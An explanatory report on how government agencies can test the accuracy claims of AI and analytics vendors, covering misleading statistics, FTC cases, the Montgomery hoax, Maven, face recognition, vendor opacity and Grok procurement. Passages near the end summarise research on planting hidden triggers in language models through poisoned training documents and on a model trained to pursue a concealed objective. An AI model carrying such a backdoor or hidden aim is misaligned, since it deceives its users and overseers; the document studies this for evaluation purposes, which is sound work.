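The choice of test data probably matters most. In December 2021, Defense One reported on an experimental Air Force program for spotting missiles. The program first used images that one sensor took at a slanting angle. When it was given images that another sensor took from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 percent of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, but its confidence scores still corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent.

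Sellers can easily manipulate the sensitivity they report, which is the share of sought items a tool catches. Most classifiers give each item a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the sought items but also raises more false alarms. A seller can quote the catch rate from a low threshold and the false-alarm rate from a high one, even though a customer can't get both at the same time.

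Definitions of error also vary. If a classifier recognises a missile launcher but places it 300 metres from its actual position, a tester might count the result as a success even though the location is too inaccurate for a gunner to use.

Accuracy figures can also leave out the cases the software rejects. Suppose it receives 1,000 photographs, rejects 200 as too blurred, and labels 760 of the other 800 correctly. It has correctly labelled 95 percent of the photographs it judged, but only 76 percent of those the agency needed labelled. Blurred photographs are common in intelligence work because the people in them are rarely posing for the camera.

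Even a fair test produces several percentages, and a seller may advertise only one. Suppose a border agency screens a million travellers, 100 of whom carry forged passports, with a tool that has the same error rates as the missile-launcher classifier. The arithmetic is the same as before, and the four figures below all describe that one result.

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
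|---|---|---|
| Share of forgers caught | 99 of 100 | 99% |
| Share of other travellers wrongly flagged | 9,999 of 999,900 | 1% |
| Share of all travellers classified correctly | 990,000 of 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 99 of 10,098 | just under 1% |

The officer who has to question the flagged travellers needs the last figure. The third figure is nearly useless here, because a program that flagged nobody would score 99.99 percent on it.

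Running the flagged travellers through the same software again won't help much, since it will tend to repeat its mistakes. The agency needs a far lower false-alarm rate. If raising the threshold cuts false alarms to one traveller in 10,000 and the tool catches 90 forgers, the officer gets 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Almost half the flags are then correct, but nine more forged passports get through.

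### What regulators and auditors found

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, has taken action against a few companies over their accuracy claims. In April 2025 it announced a case against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. In independent testing, the detector was 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text, barely better than random guessing if half the texts are machine-written. The FTC said the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

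Evolv Technologies sells AI weapon scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* summarises the charge that the scanners routinely missed weapons. In October 2022, a seven-inch knife passed through a scanner at one school, and a student was then stabbed with it. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the FTC says the false-alarm rate then rose to 50 percent.

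Evolv settled with the FTC, agreeing to stop making unsupported detection claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts. The news site PYMNTS quotes the company as "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That describes the case fairly, but the FTC regulates advertising and doesn't certify scanners, so the lack of a challenge is weak evidence that the scanners work.

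The BBC reported in 2022 that a university test centre had found that the scanners missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs, and that the public version of the centre's report left this out. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 22 to 63 percent, but even the low end is bad. In 2024 New York's police tried the scanners in the subway. In 2,749 scans, the machines gave 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, so about 9 percent of the alarms were right. Nobody knows how many weapons passed undetected.

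The third company, IntelliVision, claimed that its face-recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that it had evidence for neither claim. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, which the FTC disputed. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* puts the actual number at about 100,000 people. It also notes that government test results, which buyers could have looked up before signing a contract, undermined the accuracy claims.

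These cases can't establish how common exaggeration is, because the FTC picks cases it expects to win and the companies settled before any court tested the allegations. They do show that a seller can overstate its tool's accuracy by 45 percentage points and still have paying customers.

ShotSpotter is harder to judge, and closer to intelligence work, because often no one finds out whether an alert was correct. Its microphones pick up loud bangs across a city, software and human reviewers decide which were gunfire, and the police get an alert. The seller, now called SoundThinking, has advertised 97 percent accuracy. Chicago's inspector general examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 and found that police had recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9 percent. New York City's comptroller, who audits the city's agencies, looked at 940 alerts from June 2023. Officers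 confirmed a shooting after 13 percent, judged 5 percent unfounded, and couldn't tell for the other 82 percent.

Neither 97 percent nor 9 percent is a good measure of accuracy. SoundThinking's figure relied on police departments to report errors, so an alert that officers couldn't confirm counted as correct unless somebody complained. The auditors' figures understate the microphones' accuracy, because a gunman can fire and drive off without leaving a casing. The true rate must lie in between, and more dispatch records won't narrow the range much. The police could narrow it by firing guns and setting off fireworks at times and places unknown to the company's reviewers.

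Legal research offers a useful comparison for chatbots. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had advertised as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The tools hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of their answers, so the advertising was wrong while lawyers were already paying for them. Current models probably do much better, and those rates should not be quoted as if they described products on sale today.

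### Forecasts that the seller scores

A company that sells forecasts has even more freedom to define success. According to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*, Rhombus Power head Anshu Roy claimed in a podcast that the company's Ambient system made roughly 32,000 predictions in 2023 and that about 25,000 of them, or 78 percent, were accurate.

A seller's accuracy figure means very little without the list of predictions. If North Korea launched missiles on 20 days of a year, a program that predicted "no launch" every morning would be right 95 percent of the time. Predictions can also be so vague that almost any event confirms them ("tension will rise on the border"). Being right 78 percent of the time would be extraordinary for dated predictions of surprising events, but worse than having no system if the predictions were only about whether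 tomorrow would resemble today.

Descriptions of Rhombus's most famous forecast have changed. Its 80 percent probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, given four months ahead, is plausible for a good forecaster. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, found much bolder versions of the claim. Roy said the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day", and a letter to Ukraine's defence minister described the forecast as "accurate within 12 hours". Predicting the date is a separate claim from giving a probability of invasion. It would require the date to have been predictable months earlier, when, as Kent said of Yugoslavia, the leaders might not have decided.

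POGO drew on emails, military assessments, officials and former employees, and concluded that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Staff in at least one military command thought the company was using its friends among senior leaders to cover for product failures. A former vice president has also sued, alleging that the firm mishandled classified information to "falsely inflate" what its open-source products could do. Rhombus replied that an outside law firm had found nothing to corroborate these allegations. The company has meanwhile won a contract worth up to $200 million.

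Some of POGO's witnesses may have grudges, and neither complaints about a product nor Roy's podcast can establish an error rate. But the Pentagon could resolve much of the dispute cheaply by checking the time stamps on the 32,000 predictions and having someone with no stake in the company score their accuracy.

### Dennis Montgomery and the hidden messages

An untested claim can spread far within a government. Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Reno, Nevada, pitched his video software to Hollywood for colourising old films, and then to Las Vegas casinos for catching cheats. When neither worked out, he turned to Washington. *Montgomery v. Risen et al* (Contreras, 2016), a federal judge's ruling in a libel suit, describes what followed, largely as the journalist James Risen told it in a book. Montgomery denies that his technology was fake.

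By 2003 Montgomery's company, eTreppid, had contracts with the Air Force and Special Operations Command for software that was supposed to recognise objects in drone video. Montgomery claimed that it could pick out individual faces from a Predator drone flying high over Afghanistan. To convince visiting officers, he carried a toy bazooka into a field, and a picture of a bazooka appeared on the screen they were watching indoors.

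Montgomery's business partner, Warren Trepp, later told the FBI that Montgomery used a hidden mobile phone in the field to buzz an employee's phone in another room, and the employee then pressed a key to make the bazooka appear. Montgomery says that the former employees lied and that the Air Force verified the tests. Whoever is right, the seller chose the object, the moment and the equipment for the demonstration. The officers would have learned much more if one of them had carried out a different object at a time he chose himself.

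Later that year CIA officials came to Reno, where Montgomery told them that his software could find letters and numbers hidden in the broadcasts of Al Jazeera, the Qatari news channel. Some strings began with AF, AA or UA, the codes of Air France, American and United, followed by digits. Others resembled map coordinates. The CIA concluded that al-Qaeda was using these strings to send out its targets. The match with real flights was weak evidence, because the big airlines use so many flight numbers that a random two- or three-digit number will often be one of them.

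In December George Tenet, the CIA's director, took the findings to President George W. Bush, who grounded flights from France, Britain and Mexico. The journalist Gary Younge put the number of cancelled flights at 30. The supposed targets included the White House, Seattle's Space Needle and Tappahannock, Virginia, a town of 2,000 people. One former CIA official recalled a brief but serious discussion at the White House about shooting down airliners over the Atlantic.

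Tom Ridge, then homeland security secretary, later confirmed that there had been no secret messages. Myers and Roston reported for NBC, in *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, that he defended the decision to raise the national alert level and said the faulty analysis was a significant factor but not the only one. A CIA spokeswoman told them that the agency's job was to investigate every plausible theory thoroughly.

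The French government had the software tested instead. Its officials were angry that flights had been grounded and insisted on knowing where the warning came from, and the CIA eventually told them. A French technology firm reverse-engineered the software and concluded that an Al Jazeera picture had too few pixels to contain the hidden messages.

The CIA could have counted the pixels sooner, because the broadcasts were public. It could also have run a blind test by mixing Al Jazeera recordings with cooking programmes, removing the labels, and having somebody other than Montgomery operate the software. If the software had reported flight numbers in the cooking programmes, the CIA would have quickly learned that its results could not be trusted.

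Secrecy is a large part of why nobody checked Montgomery's claims. Daub (2014) notes in *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* that few officials knew where the information had come from, so few were in a position to doubt it. Secrecy also protected Montgomery afterwards. According to Risen, CIA officials were reluctant to tell the Pentagon about their experience, and the Pentagon went on working with him. ProPublica, citing the *New York Times*, reported that he received at least $20 million in government contracts, and the CIA never assessed how the episode had happened.

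When Montgomery and his former associates sued each other, the Justice Department invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence on grounds of national security. In 2008 officials spent three days removing references to the technology from the home computers of Montgomery's lawyer. The department's 2009 rules forbid using the privilege to prevent embarrassment. In 2013 John Brennan, then about to become CIA director, told the Senate in writing that the technology had not been a source of accurate information.

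Montgomery sued Risen in 2015 and lost. He had to show that the book was wrong about the software, but he never produced the software, so the appeal judges still had nothing to test almost fourteen years after the flights. *Dennis Montgomery v. James Risen* (Pillard, 2017), the appeal court's opinion, mentions that a court in Nevada had already imposed sanctions of $2,500 a day for his refusal to produce it. Montgomery argued that the software was classified, which the appeal judges had reason to doubt, and he ignored the FBI's offer to help find it. He maintains that it worked and that the government still uses it. Neither court ruled on whether he had committed fraud.

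The bazooka story comes mainly from Trepp, who was in a bitter legal fight with Montgomery, and its details may be wrong. The French finding, Ridge's confirmation and Brennan's answer don't depend on Trepp.

### Maven's image recognition

Project Maven's software was less accurate than human analysts at identifying tanks, according to figures from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had used it heavily. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and under 30 percent in snow.

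Those numbers are out of date, since image recognition changes a lot in two years and the system has gained many new parts. They also don't show how often the software reported a tank where there was none, which is the more dangerous error for someone choosing targets. Still, they compared people and software on the same kind of task and included bad weather, which makes them much more informative than most of what officials have said since.

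More recent statements are mainly about speed and users. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Pirate Wires that early AI models could detect cars and people in drone footage, but that the military's whiteboards, slides and emails couldn't accommodate the results. He may well be right about the paperwork, but his statement is consistent with accuracy anywhere from 60 to 99 percent. The Pentagon could repeat the 2024 comparison on current models and publish two percentages and a false-alarm rate without revealing much to an enemy.

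### Face recognition, where the best claims hold up

The best evidence for the sellers' claims comes from face recognition, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, has tested for decades. NIST runs developers' software on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the results under each company's name. In a 2018 test with 26.6 million photographs, the best programs failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. The best programs have become more accurate since then.

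A top face recognition company that claims to find nearly everyone in a database of good photographs is telling the truth. Other products are far less accurate, so a buyer can't assume they match the leader's score. NIST also reported in 2019 that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some groups of people than for others, although the most accurate programs showed much smaller differences.

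Facial recognition programs can also be much less accurate outside the laboratory. NIST's main tests largely use police mugshots and similar portraits, in which the subject faces the camera in decent light. In 2020, William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compiled NIST results that showed lower accuracy. One leading program's error rate rose from 0.1 percent on mugshots to 9.3 percent on pictures taken "in the wild". In an older test, on video of people walking through a sports venue, programs were right between 36 and 87 percent of the time, depending on the camera's position.

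A later British test showed that face recognition can also work well in the field. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition on London streets. At the setting the laboratory recommended, the system recognised 89 percent of the people on a watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000.

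In the year to September 2025, the force scanned about 3.1 million faces and recorded 2,077 alerts, of which 10 were false. Over 99 percent of the alerts were therefore correct, even though very few passers-by were on the list, which shows that a tool can be reliable at a low base rate if false alarms are rare enough. A stricter threshold may partly explain why this result is better than the laboratory's. However, the force compiled these figures itself, and it can't count the wanted people its cameras missed.

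London's police also have advantages that intelligence agencies often lack. They choose the street, the lighting and the height of the camera, people walk towards it, and the watchlist consists mostly of clear custody photographs. An analyst with a grainy picture of a man in a hat, taken from a rooftop, has none of these advantages. NIST's scores are good evidence about which product to try first, but the analyst would need further evidence that it works on such pictures.

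### A test that would settle a seller's claim

An agency can check a seller's advertised figure by testing the software on its own material, using its own definition of an error and a threshold set in advance. It should count it as a failure when the software declines to judge an item that an analyst would have had to judge. The seller shouldn't see the test items beforehand, and the people running the software shouldn't know the answers. Some contracts restrict such tests, so before signing, the agency needs to secure the right to run them.

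The agency should then measure the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, since they need different samples. The catch rate needs plenty of true cases. A tool that catches only 90 percent of forged passports has a 35 percent chance of catching all of ten, so a perfect score on ten proves little. Its chance of catching all of fifty is about half a percent. The false-alarm rate needs a large sample of ordinary cases, including blurred ones. The agency can combine the two rates with its own base rate to work out what share of the flags its officers see will be right, which is the number to compare with the seller's promise.

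Testing forecasts requires the seller to give an outsider a sealed list of every prediction before the event, each with a probability, a deadline and a definition of what would count as the event happening. The outsider would then score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The average of these squares is the Brier score, and lower is better. If missile launches happen in 5 percent of weeks, a person who says "5 percent" every week will score 0.0475 without knowing anything about missiles. A forecasting product has to beat that score to be worth buying, and it should also beat the agency's own analysts on the same questions if anyone proposes using it in their place.

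## Whether a government buyer can inspect what it has bought

An agency that tests a product on its own cases learns how often the product gets them wrong, but it may not learn why, or whether next month's version will behave the same way. *Vendor opacity* is a buyer's inability to learn how a product works, how its seller tested it or when it changed. The term covers several kinds of secrecy, each of which stops an analyst from judging a different aspect of an answer.

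### What an analyst can't know about an answer

AI companies usually describe the text their models learned from only in general terms. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot why a foreign army is massing on the border, and it replies that the troops are there for a routine autumn exercise. The analyst can't find out whether the model learned this from military historians or from articles the foreign government planted online.

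An attacker may need only a few hundred documents to plant a hidden trigger in a model. In 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes on text that included doctored documents. About 250 of these were enough to make every model respond to a hidden trigger phrase, although the largest trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. The phrase only made the models produce gibberish, which an analyst would notice, so the experiment doesn't show how many documents it would take to make a model produce subtler falsehoods.

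Undisclosed training data can also invalidate a test. An agency might check a chatbot's forecasts against twenty past border crises. If the training text included newspapers from the weeks after each crisis, the chatbot can score well by repeating what happened, and the score won't measure how well it would forecast the next crisis. To rule this out, the agency needs a reliable cutoff date for the training text.

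Secret methods make it hard for an analyst to combine a tool's output with other evidence. For example, a forecasting product might give a 70 percent chance of a missile launch this week. The analyst also has a report of fuel lorries at the launch site, which is three times as likely in a week with a launch as in one without. If the software didn't use that report, the analyst should raise the estimate to about 88 percent, because odds of 7 to 3 become 21 to 3. If it did, the estimate should stay at 70 percent. On the intelligence agencies' scale, the first estimate is "very likely" and the second is "likely". The analyst may not be able to tell which is right, because the seller may refuse to disclose the software's inputs.

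Past experience with a model is a poor guide to how it will answer after an update. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84 percent to 51 percent, partly because the later version less often followed the instruction to reason step by step. The cheaper GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same period. Those models are obsolete, but an update today could still change a model's performance this much in either direction.

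Many products also contain another company's model, as Maven did with Claude. When such a product makes a mistake, the analyst can't tell whether the fault lies in the model, the seller's hidden instructions to it, or the documents the product retrieved. And if two chatbots from different sellers run the same model and both call the border build-up an exercise, the analyst may mistake their agreement for independent corroboration.

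Finally, contracts can restrict testing or the publication of results. After the computer scientist David DeWitt published unflattering speed comparisons in the early 1980s, the database company Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other software firms did the same. Under a term like that, one agency might discover that a translation program confuses two dialects, while analysts elsewhere keep relying on the program because they haven't been told.

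### What the new contract clause gives the buyer

In autumn 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, issued a standard contract clause for language models that gives buyers some useful powers. As Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the government may run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors. The government can suspend use at any time, and a contractor must report any material change that degrades a model's performance or truthfulness within seven calendar days.

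The clause also overrides a seller's conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A standard ban on testing therefore shouldn't stop an agency from running the assessments the clause allows. It is less clear whether the agency could publish the results.

Analysts can write a lot of reports with a worse model in seven days, and the seller is the first to judge whether a change is "material". An earlier draft, described by the consultancy Winvale, had a better safeguard. It would have required sellers to keep the old model available alongside the new one for at least 30 days after a major revision, or 15 days after a minor one, so that testers could put the same questions to both.

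The clause doesn't give the government access to the product's inner workings. In the June draft, GSA stated that contractors need not disclose source code, trade secrets or model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. The same draft defined separate roles for the firms that develop, host and adapt a model and the firm that sells the finished service. GSA dropped those definitions from the final text, which instead extends duties to subcontractors that handle government data.

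GSA wrote the clause for its own government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so it may not cover a model that the Pentagon or the CIA buys under a separate agreement. For national-security agencies, Trump's June memorandum has the stronger rule on changes, since it calls for the government to approve them as well as know about them.

### What a FedRAMP approval certifies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews the security of cloud services that federal agencies use. Its approval is valuable to sellers and easy to mistake for a general mark of quality. According to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*, a company seeking approval at the High level, meant for the most sensitive unclassified work, must meet more than 400 security controls and undergo a third-party assessment and reviews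 of its documentation. These controls cover things like who can log in, how the service encrypts data and how quickly the company reports a break-in.

Like the CIA's security assessments, they don't measure whether the answers are true. An assessor will check whether an outsider could read an intercept, but has no reason to check whether a summary of it gets the date right.

Accuracy was also not a factor in deciding which chatbots to review first. In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began prioritizing AI services that offered features such as single sign-on, kept customers' data separate, and could meet its requirements within two months. They also had to be on a GSA contract and show demand from at least five large agencies, unless the government's council of chief information officers recommended them. A chatbot that invented half its citations could meet all of these criteria. OpenAI (2026)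 accurately described its approval as meeting "security, privacy, and governance expectations".

Security has some bearing on accuracy, because an intruder who can alter an agency's documents can alter the summaries too. But the security check is weakened because the companies under review pay the supposedly independent assessors, as Dudley found in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (2026). If the government adds an accuracy certificate, it should pay the testers itself.

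### How Grok spread through the agencies

Officials have tried to look inside Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and have raised concerns about it. Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue it. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) lists the reasons, citing people familiar with the matter. Officials found it hard to trace the sources of Grok's training data, thought its safeguards were weak, and believed that xAI hadn't tried hard enough to find flaws by attacking its own product. In November 2024 the NSA completed a classified review of several models and found security concerns with Grok that it didn't find with others.

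The Pentagon nevertheless gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside similar ones for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents. The Pentagon agreed to put Grok on classified networks in February 2026 and added it to GenAI.mil in August. By then, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (2026), the department's entire workforce could use it.

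Civilian agencies adopted Grok more slowly. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined more than 400 uses of AI in the 2025 federal inventories that named a seller. Only three involved Grok, all small trials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission, while 234 were based on OpenAI's technology. Staff at the health department and the Office of Personnel Management also used Grok for tasks such as writing first drafts and social-media posts. The inventories exclude the Pentagon and most national-security work, so they can't show how many intelligence analysts use Grok.

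By October, Wilkinson had added the Treasury to the list of users. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring xAI's application for FedRAMP High, although three of the department's technology staff had told Reuters that they weren't aware of anyone there using Grok.

The consumer group Public Citizen led the coalition that asked for Grok's removal in February 2026, after letters to the White House budget office the previous August and October. In the February letter, *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (Public Citizen, 2026), the groups argued that Grok's false, antisemitic and sexually exploitative output violated the administration's purchasing rules, which require accuracy and neutrality. They asked the office to suspend Grok, say whether anyone had evaluated it against those rules, and make xAI's future eligibility depend on disclosure of all safety tests and risk assessments.

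The evidence in the letter comes mostly from the public version of Grok, and much of it concerns sexual images. Such evidence is a serious reason not to buy from a company, but it doesn't show how often the government version misreads a document. The demand for test results is the best part of the letter, because those results could show whether the coalition's fears apply to the product that agencies use.

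GSA's procurement chief, Josh Gruenbaum, responded by telling the Journal that "we rigorously evaluate frontier AI models, including xAI" and that the agency had followed its procedures, but he gave no results. GSA staff had circulated a report on Grok's safety problems, and concerns had kept Grok off USAi, the agency's site for trying out models, though officials still put xAI's logo there. A Pentagon spokesman said the department was "excited" to work with the company. The budget office and xAI didn't respond to Reuters' questions.

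In March, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had done any testing and evaluation of Grok, and what it had done about the NSA's findings. Those findings may be out of date, since xAI has replaced its model several times since 2024. In Grok's favour, officials told the Journal that it was effective at playing an adversary in war games, where having few inhibitions may be useful.

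Outsiders couldn't see the tests, but opacity explains only part of what happened, because some officials had seen enough to object and their superiors went ahead. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, turned down a Grok-based product in April. A person familiar with the bid told Reuters that the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements.

### Who can do the testing

The Pentagon has cut the office best placed to report unwelcome test results. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether major military systems work in realistic conditions. On 28 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He said this would save more than $300 million a year. The office might never have examined a chatbot subscription, since it concentrates on large programmes and the armed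 services have their own testers. But it reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so its staff can tell people outside the Pentagon that a product doesn't work.

In June 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot scheme to accredit AI models for satellite images under a common evaluation framework. This is sensible for image recognition because analysts can check a model's labels against images they have already counted by hand. To be useful to a commander, the accreditation should state the model's version, the kind of sensor and the error rate. A pass without those details would hide the sort of failure the Air Force found when it changed the camera angle.

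Other parts of government can test chatbots too. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all produced information that its auditors thought could help someone carry out a terrorist attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The auditors tested for dangerous output and didn't measure accuracy, but they published results under the products' names, which neither GSA nor the NSA has done for Grok.

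The AI companies have also given some outsiders access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for publication to be delayed.

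This is far more access than a government customer normally gets, and it weakens the claim that no outsider can safely see inside a leading AI company. It doesn't replace the agencies' own testing, however, because these organisations mainly study whether a model might deceive its developers or do dangerous things by itself. A model that passes those tests can still garble an intercepted phone call. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

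### Leaving a supplier

A buyer that can't switch suppliers has little power to demand access. In 2017, New York's police were replacing Palantir's software with a system built with IBM's help. William Alden reported for BuzzFeed News that the police had their raw records but wanted the analysis that Palantir's software had produced from them, such as links between suspects, cars and addresses. The police said the company wouldn't supply it in a standard format that the new system could read. Palantir was reportedly worried about exposing its intellectual property. An intelligence service that lost such links would also lose part of the provenance of every old assessment that relied on them.

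Low prices can also create dependence. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told Reuters that near-free chatbots are meant to get federal employees to the point where they "can't imagine doing their jobs" without them. OpenAI's introductory deal has already ended, and its new agreement runs through 2028 and charges by usage (Will, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, 2026).

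The Anthropic dispute shows the same weakness, though this time the customer broke off the relationship. The government told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Reuters had found Claude in 26 of the inventory's uses. Any accuracy tests those agencies had run on Claude became useless to them. They also couldn't plan with much confidence, because in early September the commerce secretary suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune", and the Pentagon's technology chief then said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

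### The case for secrecy, and testing from outside

Sellers have a reasonable case for keeping some things secret. Much of the difference between AI products lies in their hidden instructions and workflows. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) argues that companies probably can't patent these and generally can't copyright them, so trade-secret law is almost their only protection. That protection ends once the secret is out. Disclosure can also help enemies, because someone who knows exactly how a classifier identifies missile launchers can work out how to disguise one. Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw its clause entirely.

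These are good arguments against publication but much weaker ones against showing the material to a few government testers with security clearances. Defence companies have shared aircraft designs with the Pentagon on those terms for decades. Sellers could fairly ask that the testers not go to work for a competitor soon afterwards.

They could also say that inspection is unnecessary. In *black-box testing*, a tester puts questions to a product and scores the answers without seeing how it works. This is enough to measure ordinary accuracy, and it works better than inspection, because nobody can determine an error rate by reading billions of model weights, but testing the product on several hundred old intercepts gives a decent estimate. An agency that can do only one should choose testing.

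Black-box testing is bad at finding rare faults, especially deliberately hidden ones. Suppose a model gives a false answer only when a question mentions a certain general, and one question in 100,000 does. A test of 3,000 random questions has about a 3 percent chance of including even one such question. Someone who knew the training data or could examine the model's internals might have a better chance of finding the fault.

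In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment was very small, with four teams and one model, and the researchers had planted the aim themselves. Still, the result counts against any claim that outside testing is always enough.

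An agency could avoid most of the secrecy by using a fully open model, which GSA defines as one whose design, weights, code and training data are all public. Only the weights of an open-weight model are public, so the uncertainty about training data remains. But the strongest models on the market are neither fully open nor open-weight, and for most work a model that is easier to inspect would not be worth using if it made twice as many mistakes.

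### The access that would settle it

Agencies could find out by experiment whether they need to look inside the tools they buy. A government laboratory could plant 50 faults of different kinds in copies of a commercial model and give two groups of testers equal time to find them. One group would have only a user's access, while the other would also have the training data, the weights and the hidden instructions. If the first group found nearly all the serious faults, sellers could keep their secrets with little harm to anyone. If it missed many that the second group found, agencies would have a strong reason to insist on inside access for any tool that helps to choose targets or warn of attacks.

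Agencies need some kinds of access whatever the outcome. Testers must know which version of the software is running, which company's model it uses, when the model's training text ends, and which sources the software used for a particular answer. Agencies also need to keep the old version running while they test the new one, share the results with other agencies, and keep their analysis when they stop using the product. A seller can provide all of this without handing over the model's weights.

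## Whether the word "intelligence" and fluent answers raise trust

An official who can't inspect a tool and hasn't seen it tested has to judge it mostly by its name and its prose. The name very often includes the word "intelligence", which has two meanings.

### A mental ability, or information for a decision-maker

"Intelligence" can mean the ability to reason and learn, or information that someone has assessed for a decision-maker, as in "Central Intelligence Agency". In *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949), Sherman Kent used the word for a kind of knowledge, the organisation that produces it and the work of producing it. None of these is a mental ability, so calling an organisation an intelligence service does not imply that its staff are intelligent.

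John McCarthy and three colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, when they proposed a summer workshop on the idea that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Congress later chose a much less ambitious definition. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for AI programmes applies the term to machine-based systems that pursue human-defined objectives and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions", and does not require those outputs to be accurate.

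A careless reader could therefore assume that, because the CIA's reports are called intelligence, an artificial intelligence product must write the same kind of report. A product's name can suggest this argument even though nobody would defend it if they saw it written out.

Recorded Future, an American company, sells "threat intelligence", mainly about hackers. The phrase is standard in computer security and originally took "intelligence" from spying. But it covers anything from a list of malicious internet addresses to a written judgement about who was behind an attack, and only the judgement is an assessment. In 2023 the company added Recorded Future AI, which uses an OpenAI model to write summaries, so it now uses "intelligence" both in the sense taken from spying and in the sense of artificial intelligence.

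Interos, which maps companies' suppliers, sells "supply chain risk intelligence". Quantexa, a British firm with bank and government customers, sells a "Decision Intelligence Platform". Much of Quantexa's work is identifying which records refer to the same person or company and how those people and companies are connected. That is valuable, but the name suggests better decisions, and showing that would require comparing decisions made with and without the software. Unlike the accuracy claims that the FTC challenged, a name like this contains no figure that a test could disprove.

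### McDermott's "wishful mnemonics"

In his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized fellow researchers for giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research was supposed to show. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics" and thought programmers would be the first to be fooled by them.

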